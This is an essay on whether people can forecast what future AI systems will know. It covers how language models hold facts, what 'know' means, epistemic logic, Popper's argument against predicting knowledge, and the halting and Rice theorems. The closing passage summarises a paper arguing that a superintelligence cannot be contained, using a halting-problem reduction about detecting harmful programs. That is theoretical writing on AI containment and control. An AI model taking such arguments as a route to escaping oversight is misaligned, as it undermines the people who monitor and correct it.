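# Whether people can know what future AI systems will know

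## What is being predicted when people predict a machine's knowledge

A forecast of machine knowledge is an estimate of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system, usually one that nobody has built yet, will know or be able to find out. Mathematicians make such forecasts when they choose a problem they hope will still be open in five years, and security agencies do so when they decide how long a cipher will stay safe. Much of the disagreement over these forecasts comes from the word "know". A person may know a fact today, know that some future system will be able to settle a question, or know what words that system will produce, and can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

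Most current forecasts concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### How a language model comes to have answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how these models usually work and how they are trained. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "To be or not to", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good network puts most of the probability on "be". The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to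 reduce the error, repeating this over millions or billions of examples.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, often uses trillions of words from websites, books, articles and code. The resulting model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. In a second stage, developers train it on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies so that it can hold a conversation.

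No one ever enters a list of facts into the system, yet its output, meaning the text or action it produces on a given occasion, is often correct. The system can arrive at a correct output in several ways.

Some facts end up in a model's parameters. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses work by Meng and colleagues, who identified where a network represents a fact and then edited it. For example, an edit can make a network place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris, and the change carries over to prompts similar in meaning to the targeted one. A stored fact is one that a model can state from its parameters alone, without looking anything up.

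A model works out other answers. For example, a model that can do the arithmetic can give the weekday of a date in 2391, even if no document states it.

A model can also look things up if it has a search engine or the user pastes in a document. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how much this helps, using small models whose entire pretraining text is public. They picked out questions whose answers appear in that text. On questions people had typed into Google, their largest models, with 2.2 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer about a quarter of the time from memory and about half the time when given the relevant passage. Even with a passage to read, the models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in pretraining, so the effects of memory and look-up are hard to separate completely.

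Finally, a model may find something new. It can do this by the same process it uses to work out any other answer. The result is a discovery because nobody had found it before.

### What "know" can mean

Someone who says that a model knows the date of a battle may mean only that it once printed the right date, which is weak evidence of knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that the answer may change with the phrasing of the question or the method of picking tokens, and that a model can print a wrong answer even while assigning a higher probability to the right one. They therefore measure knowledge by how the model ranks answers. The model scores correct answers and plausible but incorrect ones, such as "Paris" and "London" for the capital of France, and the measure is the share of all correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.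 A model knows a fact perfectly if this share is 1 for every phrasing of the question.

The scores may come from the probabilities that a model gives to its words or from its internal workings. Using the internal workings brings in another sense of "know", which is having an internal state that carries the information. Millière and Buckner write that philosophers commonly require such a state to vary reliably with the thing it represents and to be used by the system. Their best illustration is a network that learned the board game Othello purely from lists of moves. Researchers could read the position of the pieces off its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to flip a piece, the network's next moves became legal ones for the altered board. The evidence is weaker for factual statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work the same survey covers, tested classifiers meant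 to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The classifiers did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had learned from.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts as knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues reviewed the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge, formalised versions of them for language models, and found that research on language processing uses the word inconsistently. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. He allowed that the idea of beliefs at least makes sense for a whole dialogue system with a model at its core. Millière and Buckner reject the general form of this inference, arguing that the objective a system was trained on does not fully describe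 what it does after training. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers coined "instrumental knowledge" as a cautious term for what these systems have, some cognitive scientists objected that the systems "don't know anything" in the human sense.

Cappelen and Dever are at the other extreme. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes and criticises, is that ChatGPT "can know and believe things" as people do. They argue from the fact that we readily and reliably say the chatbot answered a question. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that it answered also justifies saying that it has them. But a sceptic about machine beliefs can reject the first step by denying that the chatbot answers anything in the sense that presupposes beliefs and intentions.

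Between these camps are views that tie belief or knowledge to explanation. Budding proposes tacit knowledge, an internal structure that causes and explains a whole family of answers. The Eiffel Tower edit is the kind of evidence that would support this. Interpretationists look only at behavior. They hold that a system has a belief if we can predict what it does well enough by assuming that it has the belief and is rational. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a version of this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In each of three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease, they took 500 cases and gave a model 16 differently framed requests about each. From some of the replies they inferred a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other replies. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the replies in the right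 order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, but they did much worse for weaker models.

That is a good reason to talk about belief when predicting a strong model, at least on yes-or-no questions. It doesn't justify talking about knowledge, because a model can hold a perfectly coherent belief that is false, and neither a person nor a machine can know something false.

A forecaster can get by without settling who is right, since the parties mostly differ over how to describe the same behaviour. The following definition will do for forecasting:

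A system knows the answer to a question, under stated conditions, if it gives the true answer on nearly every try, however the question is worded, and guessing cannot explain its success.

The stated conditions include the time allowed, the tools, and the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that people use to get a model to show what it can do. A system that finds a date by web search knows it under conditions that permit searching, and perhaps not under others. The clause about guessing matters most for yes-or-no questions, because a program that always prints "yes" gives the true answer to half of them every time. Asking a batch of similar questions with differing answers solves this problem, but when there is only one question, the system has to supply something that others can check, such as a proof or a document. A drawback of the definition is that a model that holds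 the right answer internally but never gives it does not count as knowing it.

### Five targets

With "know" fixed, a forecast can still aim at quite different things:

1. How much will the system know?
2. Which questions will it be able to settle?
3. What is the true answer to a question?
4. What will the system output on one occasion?
5. When will any of this happen?

A forecaster in September 2025 might consider two questions. The first is the founding year of an obscure bridge, invented for this example, whose date appears in one county survey and almost nowhere else. The second is whether two n-digit whole numbers can be multiplied in fewer than n log n steps.

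The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so for two n-digit numbers the work grows as n squared. Multiplying 12 by 34 takes four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Scientific American uses this example to introduce Karatsuba's method, which needs only three. Only the sum of the two middle products is needed, and a single multiplication, (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, gives that sum once the outer products 3 and 8 are subtracted. The sum is 10, so the total is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. The saving compounds on long numbers. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven got the growth down to n log n, which for a million digits means something like 20 million steps instead of a trillion, leaving constant factors aside. Science News' *Mathematicians may have found the fastest way to multiply huge numbers* reported that their method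 could prove to be the fastest possible. In the multiplication question, "fewer" steps means slower growth as n increases, so a method can use fewer steps in that sense and still be useless in practice.

A forecast of how much a system will know is an estimate of a total, and people can often estimate a total without knowing anything about the individual items in it. Our forecaster might reasonably expect a 2027 model to have stored few county bridge dates. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the larger models were less than half as accurate on answers found in one to five documents as on answers found in more than fifty. But the forecaster still wouldn't know whether the model had stored the date of the one bridge. Likewise, someone could expect AI to solve 10 of 500 listed open problems in mathematics without knowing whether multiplication would be among them.

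The questions a system can settle depend heavily on the information it can access. If the county survey is online and the system can search for it, the system will almost certainly find the bridge's date. Offline, it probably won't. If the only copy of the survey burned and the stones give no clue, even a very intelligent system couldn't find the date. A forecaster can also know that a system will know whether something is true without knowing the answer themselves. In the multiplication example, the forecaster could expect an AI system to settle the question without having a view on the answer.

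One possible target of prediction is the true answer, which does not depend on machines. For the bridge, the forecaster can look up the founding year in the county archive and then be certain that any system that knows the founding year will give the year found there. For multiplication, nobody could look up the answer in 2025, so people could have at most a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

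That credence is easily mistaken for the probability that the answer will be "yes" if AI settles the question. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a forecaster thought a faster method only 10 per cent likely to exist. If one existed, AI had a 20 per cent chance of finding it by the end of 2026. If none existed, AI had a 1 per cent chance of proving so by then, since proving that no method can do better is usually far harder than finding one that does. The chance that AI would settle the question is then 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.029, of which 0.020 comes from the case in which a faster method exists. So a forecaster who thought "no" nine times as likely as "yes" should still have given "yes" a probability of about 69 per cent if AI settled the question by then. The answer turned out to be "yes" in October 2026, when OpenAI published a faster method that came from one of its models. Very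 few people would have predicted that the old barrier could fall, according to a summary of the results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

Predicting the output on one occasion is usually harder than any of this. Even a model that knows the founding year may write it in a sentence, in a table or after a paragraph of background, and the choice of tokens is partly random. Predicting the full text of the multiplication algorithm in 2025 would have required having the algorithm. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, distinguish a system's behaviour from the validity of its results, using the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can predict each turn and braking point of a journey, but the passengers only need to know whether the car will get them there safely. They also note that a program that sends every complaint to the wrong department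 is as predictable as one that never errs. Similarly, the forecaster could be confident that a small offline model would give the wrong year for the bridge without knowing which year it would print.

When a system will know something depends on additional causes. It can't know about the bridge until someone scans the survey and, if the forecast is about stored facts, until the next pretraining run after that. Multiplication required a sufficiently able model and someone to give it the problem. A laboratory may also have a result for some time before anyone outside hears of it, and a forecast should make clear which of these dates it concerns.

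### Wording a forecast

Nearly every term in the forecast "AI will understand physics by 2030" is ambiguous. "AI" might include a secret laboratory model or only products on sale. "Physics" might mean a school syllabus or the unsolved problems of the field, and "by 2030" might mean by the start or the end of that year. The least clear term is "understand", which, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes, has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts. Two people could watch the same machine for a decade and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

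Forecasters can avoid the ambiguity of "know" by predicting how a system will do on a test. An obvious choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing systems, but existing systems may already pass it, leaving nothing to forecast. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts, avoided this by rejecting any question that a leading model could answer at the time. The model GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent on it when chatbots were scoring above 90 per cent on popular tests, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). The low starting score was partly a product of the selection, so a forecaster who treats the later rise as pure growth in knowledge will overestimate the growth. Published questions can also end up in training text, so questions whose answers do not exist yet are safer.

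Next come the system, the tools, the number of tries and the date. Last is the resolution criterion, the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true, which should also cover what happens if the test goes wrong. One possible result:

> By 31 December 2029, at least one AI system on sale to the public will have correctly predicted the outcomes of at least 80 per cent of a set of 100 physics experiments. In January 2029, five physicists will choose experiments that have not yet taken data, have two possible outcomes, and split the physicists three to two over which outcome to expect. The system will be tested in February. It will have one day per experiment to give one final answer, and may run code and read anything already published, but will receive no human help. The physicists will mark its answers against the published results. Experiments without a result by 31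 December 2029 will be dropped, and if fewer than 50 remain, the forecast will be void.

Requiring that the physicists disagree excludes experiments whose results are in any textbook. A critic may still object that predicting outcomes is not understanding. The objection has some force, since Millière and Buckner warn that systems can get the right answer by exploiting a superficial pattern. The forecaster can partly address it by adding a second test, in which the physicists change one condition of each experiment so that the outcome should reverse. The rest of the objection concerns what "understand" means, and waiting until a particular date will not settle that.

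The last step is to attach a probability to the prediction. Zhou and colleagues score predictions with measures such as the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.7, the average score is 0.21, and no other stated probability would give a lower average. Saying 0.9 to sound more certain would raise the average to 0.25.

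## Which forecasts logic rules out

A forecast can have clear wording, a date and a probability even though nobody is in a position to make it. Several philosophers have argued that this is true of every forecast of new knowledge, because anyone who could say what people or machines will discover would already have discovered it. The argument works against one kind of forecast, but most forecasts about AI are of other kinds.

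### Knowing what a system will know

Knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever someone knows is true. Suppose a forecaster knows today that a 2030 model will know that the bridge in the earlier example dates from 1790. The model can know this only if it is true, so the forecaster can infer that the bridge dates from 1790 and already knows the date.

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, makes the steps explicit. For any statement p, "Kf p" means the forecaster now knows that p, "Ks p" means the system will know that p, and the arrow means "if … then".

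1. Kf Ks p. The forecaster knows that the system will know that p. This is the assumption.
2. Ks p → p. If the system will know that p, then p is true, because knowledge is factive.
3. Kf (Ks p → p). The forecaster knows step 2, as does anyone who understands the word "know".
4. Kf p. The forecaster knows that p.

The move to step 4 relies on closure, the assumption that someone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B. This idealises people a little, since a person may never put the two facts together. Some philosophers reject closure even for people who do. In Fred Dretske's example, a zoo visitor can tell by looking that an animal is a zebra, but cannot tell by looking that it isn't a mule painted with stripes, even though being a zebra implies not being a painted mule. This exception does little to help a forecaster, because evidence that a system will know that p has to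 include evidence that p is true.

The statement also needs a date. "The tallest building in the world is in Africa" could be false now and true in 2030, so a forecaster who doesn't know it now could still know that a model will know it in 2030. Including the year in the statement removes this exception.

Forecasters who give only a probability face a similar constraint. Since a system can know p only if p is true, the probability that it will know p cannot exceed the probability of p. Someone who gives 70 per cent to the forecast "by 2040 AI will have established that Mars once had life" must give at least 70 per cent to Mars having had life. Forecasters can easily break this rule if they concentrate on how capable AI will be and forget to ask whether p is true.

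A forecaster can know that a system will know *whether* p without knowing whether p. Suppose the forecaster has never seen the county survey but knows that the county will scan it and that the 2030 model will be able to search it. As far as the forecaster can tell, either the bridge was built before 1800 and the model will know that it was, or it wasn't and the model will know that it wasn't. In epistemic logic, a person knows whatever holds in every possibility that their information leaves open. In both possibilities the model knows whether the bridge was built before 1800, so the forecaster knows that it will. The answer differs between them, so the forecaster doesn't know the answer. In symbols, Kf (Ks p or Ks not-p) is true while Kf p and Kf not-p are both false. Factivity adds only Kf (p or not-p), which is true of every forecaster.

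A forecaster can even know that a system will know things the forecaster does not, just as a parent can know this about a daughter starting medical school. But neither the forecaster nor the parent can give an example, because nobody can know of a particular p both that someone else will know it and that they don't know it themselves. For the forecaster, that would be Kf (Ks p and not Kf p). By the four steps above, the first half implies that the forecaster knows p. The forecaster also knows the second half, so it must be true that the forecaster does not know p, which is a contradiction.

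A model's outputs, unlike its knowledge, can be false. A forecaster may know that a model will print "1790" and know that 1790 is wrong. But if the forecaster knows that the model will be right, predicting its output gives the forecaster the answer. For anyone who knows that a system is reliable, predicting its answer is therefore at least as hard as answering the question.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

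Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument against predicting knowledge in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appears in Spanish in *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972). By historicism he meant the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict the course of history, and that they can do so by finding its laws or trends. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism is the usual example. Popper argued in five steps:

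1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, to serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So the historicists' aim is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

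*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have foreseen what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and controlling population. The example supports Popper in part, because it shows how new knowledge can make a forecast wrong. But a contemporary who expected farming to improve, without knowing how, would have made a better forecast than Malthus.

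In the same preface, Popper ruled out predicting history only so far as new knowledge may influence it. He accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting that certain events will happen under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, most predictions in natural science are also conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system, unlike modern society, is isolated and repeats itself. By this standard, "if a laboratory trains this model on this text, it will know most capital cities" is an ordinary scientific prediction. "AI will know most capital cities by a certain date" also depends on laboratories, investors and governments continuing to behave in a certain way.

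The argument depends on step 2. Popper briefly defended it by saying that if knowledge grows at all, we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example that anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

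In *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire), David Gordon objects that the defence works only because of how Popper defines his terms. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and don't know now, then by definition nobody knows any of it now. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, just as Popper's definition doesn't show that people will ever know anything they don't know now. Much of what they will know, including today's mathematics and science, is easy to predict.

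Gordon is right about the logic. Popper wrote "if" knowledge grows, so he wasn't trying to derive growth from a definition, but his conclusion therefore depends on an observation about history as well as on logic. Gordon accepts the observation and would himself bet that unforeseen knowledge will influence history. The remaining dispute is about how much that knowledge will upset forecasts. Gordon points out that even if nobody can know *all* the important developments to come, somebody might still know one of them, perhaps the fall of capitalism. To defeat a particular forecast, a critic therefore has to show that unforeseen knowledge is likely to affect it. For example, the possibility of unforeseen medical discoveries is a good reason to doubt a forecast of life expectancy in 2100, but not a forecast of an eclipse.

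According to Gordon, Popper used "knowledge" to mean roughly what people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines. People accept some falsehoods, so knowledge in this sense can be false, and the four-step argument doesn't apply to it. A historian might reasonably expect a university to adopt a fashionable theory that she thinks is wrong. Rational people cannot treat their own future opinions this way. If a scientist is certain that Friday's evidence will leave her 90 per cent confident in a theory, and that she will judge the evidence well, she should be 90 per cent confident today. So a forecaster who expects good evidence to convince careful experts of a theory has a reason to start believing it now, but one who expects a model to repeat a popular error has no such reason to believe the error.

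### Predicting oneself and predicting another system

Popper defends step 2 more formally with a separate claim that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. By the time the predictor has worked out the result, it is too late for a prediction.

A hypothetical case shows why this is plausible. A computer needs from Monday to Sunday to find the two prime factors of a large number. To predict on Monday which factors it will print on Sunday, it would have to find them on Monday, so they would no longer be new on Sunday. It can still predict that it will print two numbers, that their product will be the original number, and roughly when it will finish.

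In this case, a faster computer could still find the factors by Wednesday and predict exactly what the slower one will print, because the limit applies only to self-prediction. Popper closed this gap by extending the claim to "societies" of predictors. If we count the two computers as one system, that system first has the result on Wednesday and could not have predicted it on Monday. In the same way, if someone worked out in 2026 what an AI system will discover in 2030, their society would have the discovery in 2026. This rules out predicting the content of a discovery that is new to everyone. People can still predict what another member of their society will learn, as teachers do every year, or that a model will know the date of a bridge.

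It is unclear how good the formal proof is. Popper tried three versions in a 1950 essay that he later said no longer satisfied him. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009), Rummens and Cuypers find that two of these rest on the practical limits of a physical predictor, which cannot describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. The third uses a mathematical question about the consistency of a computer's own information, which the computer cannot settle. They reply that an engineer could build a computer that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and anyone could predict that message. Popper published a fuller treatment in 1982 as *The Open Universe*. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed it in the *London Review of Books*, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.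 The qualification "with certainty" is important because few AI forecasters claim to be certain.

Rummens and Cuypers offer a simpler case, in which one system predicts another. A predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to say which number a second machine will choose. The second machine reads the slip and chooses the other number, so whatever the predictor writes will be wrong, and more knowledge or computing power won't help. The second machine's choice can still be known. If the predictor always writes 0 when it can find no correct answer, everyone, including the predictor, knows that the machine will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote 1 instead, the machine would choose 0.

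The trap works only if the machine sees the prediction and is set to contradict it. An observer who keeps the prediction in a sealed envelope can be right every time. Language models that search the web can read forecasts about themselves, so a developer could build this trap by instructing a model to contradict any published forecast of its answers. Such an instruction can change a model's answers much more easily than its knowledge. A model that has read "this model will know the date of the bridge" can refuse to give the date, but reading the forecast won't make it forget. McDonough describes a milder human case, in which capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy capitalism and change their practices to prevent it.

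Scholars remain divided over Popper's argument. Peter Urbach argued in 1978 that none of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. Eerik Lagerspetz defended the argument against some of its critics in 2004, but concluded that it too relies on a weak form of historicism. One reason to think so is that step 1 yields a conclusion about the future only if knowledge keeps growing and shaping events, which is itself a broad prediction about history. Alexander Rosenberg wrote in 1993 about scientific innovation as a limit on social prediction. He shared the older view that claims to scientific knowledge should pass predictive tests. On that view, unpredictable discoveries also limit how much social scientists can claim to know.

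### Deutsch's version

The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He separates prediction, which draws conclusions about the future from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He counts forecasts that depend on the content of future discoveries as prophecy. Deutsch observes that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they did not even consider them unlikely.

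This version of the argument applies to anyone or anything that creates new explanations, so it limits outside forecasters as much as a system predicting itself. It also threatens the obvious reply to Popper's argument, which is to forecast a probability instead of a definite outcome, because people can't assign 5 per cent to a possibility that has never occurred to them.

Followers of Popper have a further objection to probabilities. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, report Popper's view that seeing another white swan does not make it any more probable that all swans are white. On this view, evidence can refute general theories but never make them more probable. The objection concerns universal laws, whereas a forecast that a particular system will pass a particular test by a particular date concerns a single event.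 Such a forecast can also be publicly shown to be false, as Popper required of scientific claims.

According to Velthoven and Marcus, Deutsch thinks that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like creativity, is achievable but will first require a breakthrough in philosophy that explains how people come up with explanations. This is a fairly detailed forecast about future knowledge, since it covers what people must discover and in what order, and his own argument is a reason to be less confident in it. Velthoven and Marcus went further and wrote that AI "does not formulate new scientific explanations". But the faster method for multiplying whole numbers that OpenAI published in October 2026 came from an AI model. They might deny that an algorithm is an explanation, but they describe knowledge as the explanations that best solve the problems at hand, and that description seems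 to include a method that solved a famous problem.

### Discoveries that nobody can yet describe

Conceptual novelty, meaning a discovery that cannot be stated in the concepts available before it, is a stronger limit than factivity. Factivity stops a forecaster from *knowing* that a system will know p while p is still uncertain, but the forecaster can still state p and give it a probability. If the concepts needed to state p do not exist, the forecaster can do neither.

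Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives an example set in the Stone Age. One person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, so the first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel, the first person has already invented it, so the prediction that somebody will invent it in the next ten years fails.

The example works so well because inventing the wheel consists almost entirely of having the idea. With other inventions, having the idea is the easy part. People imagined flying machines for centuries before anyone built one that worked. Gordon mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They could name the invention because they could describe what it would do, which was to show distant events as they happened. Perhaps even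 the Stone Age forecaster could have said, "Within ten years someone will find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four." The forecaster could say this without inventing anything, because it describes an effect and not the mechanism that produces it.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that both the questions and the answers of the future are hidden from us. Nobody in antiquity could have wondered about the half-life of californium, because the question requires the ideas of a radioactive element and a rate of decay. New questions usually arise from answers to earlier ones, but sometimes from accidents. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur happened to inoculate some chickens with a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill but recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. That result first gave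 him a reason to ask how weakened germs protect against disease.

Questions that nobody can ask yet limit what anyone can say about how much a system will know in total. Rescher contrasts knowledge with oil. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the earth and how much of it they have explored, but nobody knows how much there is to know. "By 2040 AI will know half of physics" is therefore an empty forecast unless it refers to half of some list. "AI will solve 250 of these 500 problems" is a meaningful forecast, but a list drawn up today contains only questions that someone today could ask. AI systems might transform physics by answering questions that are not on the list, even if they leave most of the listed problems unsolved. They might also solve every problem on the list and change little else in physics.

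### How general forecasts survive

Rescher saw no inherent problem in predicting *that* scientists will make a certain discovery, as opposed to predicting what it will consist of. He also thought some of the content of future knowledge was easy to predict. For example, people will still know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon and have roughly the same figure for the speed of sound. Any capable AI model in 2035 will presumably know both.

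For everything less settled, he held that the more detailed a claim is, the less secure it is. Someone looking at a tree may estimate that it is about 25 feet high, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35. They can have no doubt that it is between an inch and 100 yards, but that range gives hardly any information. This follows from a basic rule of probability, that a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. "By 2035 an AI system will design an approved drug for pancreatic cancer" implies "by 2035 an AI system will design an approved drug for some cancer", so the second forecast must be at least as probable as the first.

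The rule compares only forecasts that are nested in this way, so it doesn't show that vague forecasts are safe in general or that detailed ones are hopeless. In the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently worked out that an unseen planet could explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, then found Neptune. Adams and Le Verrier could predict the planet's place in the sky because astronomers already had the concept of a planet and a theory precise enough to locate one.

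The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs before anyone knew about fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that would make them possible. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Robert Millikan replied that it was highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Both men had the concept of energy inside atoms, but neither had the concept of a chain reaction. The discovery of fission refuted Millikan's denial and was consistent with Soddy's vaguer expectation. The example shows only that ignorance of a mechanism does not prove impossibility. It does not show that denials are riskier than predictions when the mechanism is unknown. A denial has to hold for every mechanism that anyone might find, but many predicted machines were never built.

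Philosophers have defended forecasts at this middle level of detail. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (Macdonald, 1995) cites Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger as defending social prediction by appeal to the *type* of future knowledge. A forecaster might predict that researchers will find a cheaper way of storing electricity, and work out the effect on power prices, without describing the battery. Logic does not rule out such a forecast, and it can be useful because the economic effects depend mainly on the battery's cost and capacity. It is not enough when the consequences depend on the details, as they do for someone planning a mine, who needs to know which metals the battery will contain.

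Macdonald also describes a way of handling surprises, taken from G. A. Cohen's defence of Marx. Cohen argues that societies tend to develop their productive powers in normal conditions, so a meteor that destroyed human society would not refute his theory. AI forecasters can likewise add "unless an unforeseen discovery intervenes". Adding this clause is honest, but it can be used to excuse any failed forecast. A forecaster who uses it should say beforehand which kinds of event would count, or else leave it out and lower the probability.

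The forecast about 100 physics experiments in the previous section avoids most of these difficulties. It is only about how many of the system's predictions will be correct (at least 80), not which outcomes the system will predict. It also leaves open what theory the system will use, which could involve concepts that no physicist has. The five physicists could mark every answer without understanding how the system reached any of them. They can do so only because people will have chosen the experiments and the possible outcomes, so the test would miss a discovery about something nobody had thought to measure.

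### Sorting a forecast

The following questions determine whether a forecast is impossible, possible or can't yet be stated. A forecast is "impossible" if nobody could know it was correct when making it, though a guess might still come true.

1. Do the concepts exist? A forecast that would have to describe a theory or device nobody has conceived is not yet statable. Describing an effect instead, such as a cost, a cure rate or a score, may turn it into a possible forecast.
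2. Does the forecast name a particular statement that the system will know? It is possible, provided that the forecaster thinks the statement at least as probable as the forecast. It is impossible if the forecaster claims to know that the system will know the statement, but doesn't know whether the statement is true.
3. Does it say only that the system will settle a question, or how many questions from a list it will settle? It is possible, even if nobody has any idea of the answers.
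4. Does a person, machine or whole society predict the full content of its own future discovery? That is impossible before it has made the discovery. Predicting the date, the subject or the form of the answer is possible.
5. Will the system see the forecast, and is it set to do the opposite? A correct forecast is then impossible to show it, but possible to keep in a sealed envelope.
6. Could an unforeseen discovery upset the forecast? It is still possible, but the forecaster should either lower the probability or state in advance which discoveries would void it.

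## Whether a program's output can be known without running it

An AI model is a computer program, so anyone who has a copy of it, the prompt and the random numbers it uses can find its answer by running the copy. A forecaster usually wants to get the answer with less computation, or wants a guarantee that covers every prompt a user might type. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, limits such guarantees, but people also cite it for limits it does not impose.

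### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine which is which in every case. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Given the text of any program and an input, H would always print a correct answer, either "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes in the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if H prints "halts" and stops if H prints "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H prints, so H's answer is wrong and no such program can exist.

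Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs show a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can always tell which ones show it. This applies, for example, to whether a program will ever print 1790. Removing a program's print commands and adding a last line that prints 1790 produces a new program that prints 1790 exactly if the old one halts. A perfect detector of 1790-printing could therefore be used to tell whether any program halts. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines.

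Both theorems rule out a single method that accepts every program and input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A method can still meet any two of these conditions. For example, a checker that is allowed to print "don't know" can be right whenever it prints anything else.

The theorems do not rule out knowing what one particular program will do on one particular input. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and an exponent n above 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halts if it finds them. Running the program could never show that it runs forever, because a solution might always turn up later. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that it never halts. But *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that for every formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, there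 is a program that runs forever although nobody can prove this within the system. A stronger system may prove it for that program, but will have unprovable cases of its own.

Whether a program will produce a given output within a time limit can always be determined by running it. For example, running a program for a billion steps shows whether it prints 1790 within that many steps. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and developers cap the number of tokens in a reply, so it always stops. An AI agent, in which a program calls a model repeatedly, may run indefinitely unless someone sets a limit.

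Nobody in 2026 has the parameters of a 2030 model. This is a more basic obstacle to knowing what the model will print, and it has nothing to do with either theorem.

### The theorems applied to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting theorem to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, an AI smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. The proof works like the 1790 example. It describes a program that runs another program in isolation and then harms humans. It causes harm if and only if the other program halts, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem. To apply this to a superintelligence, the paper assumes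 that the machine can run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes a command that harms people.

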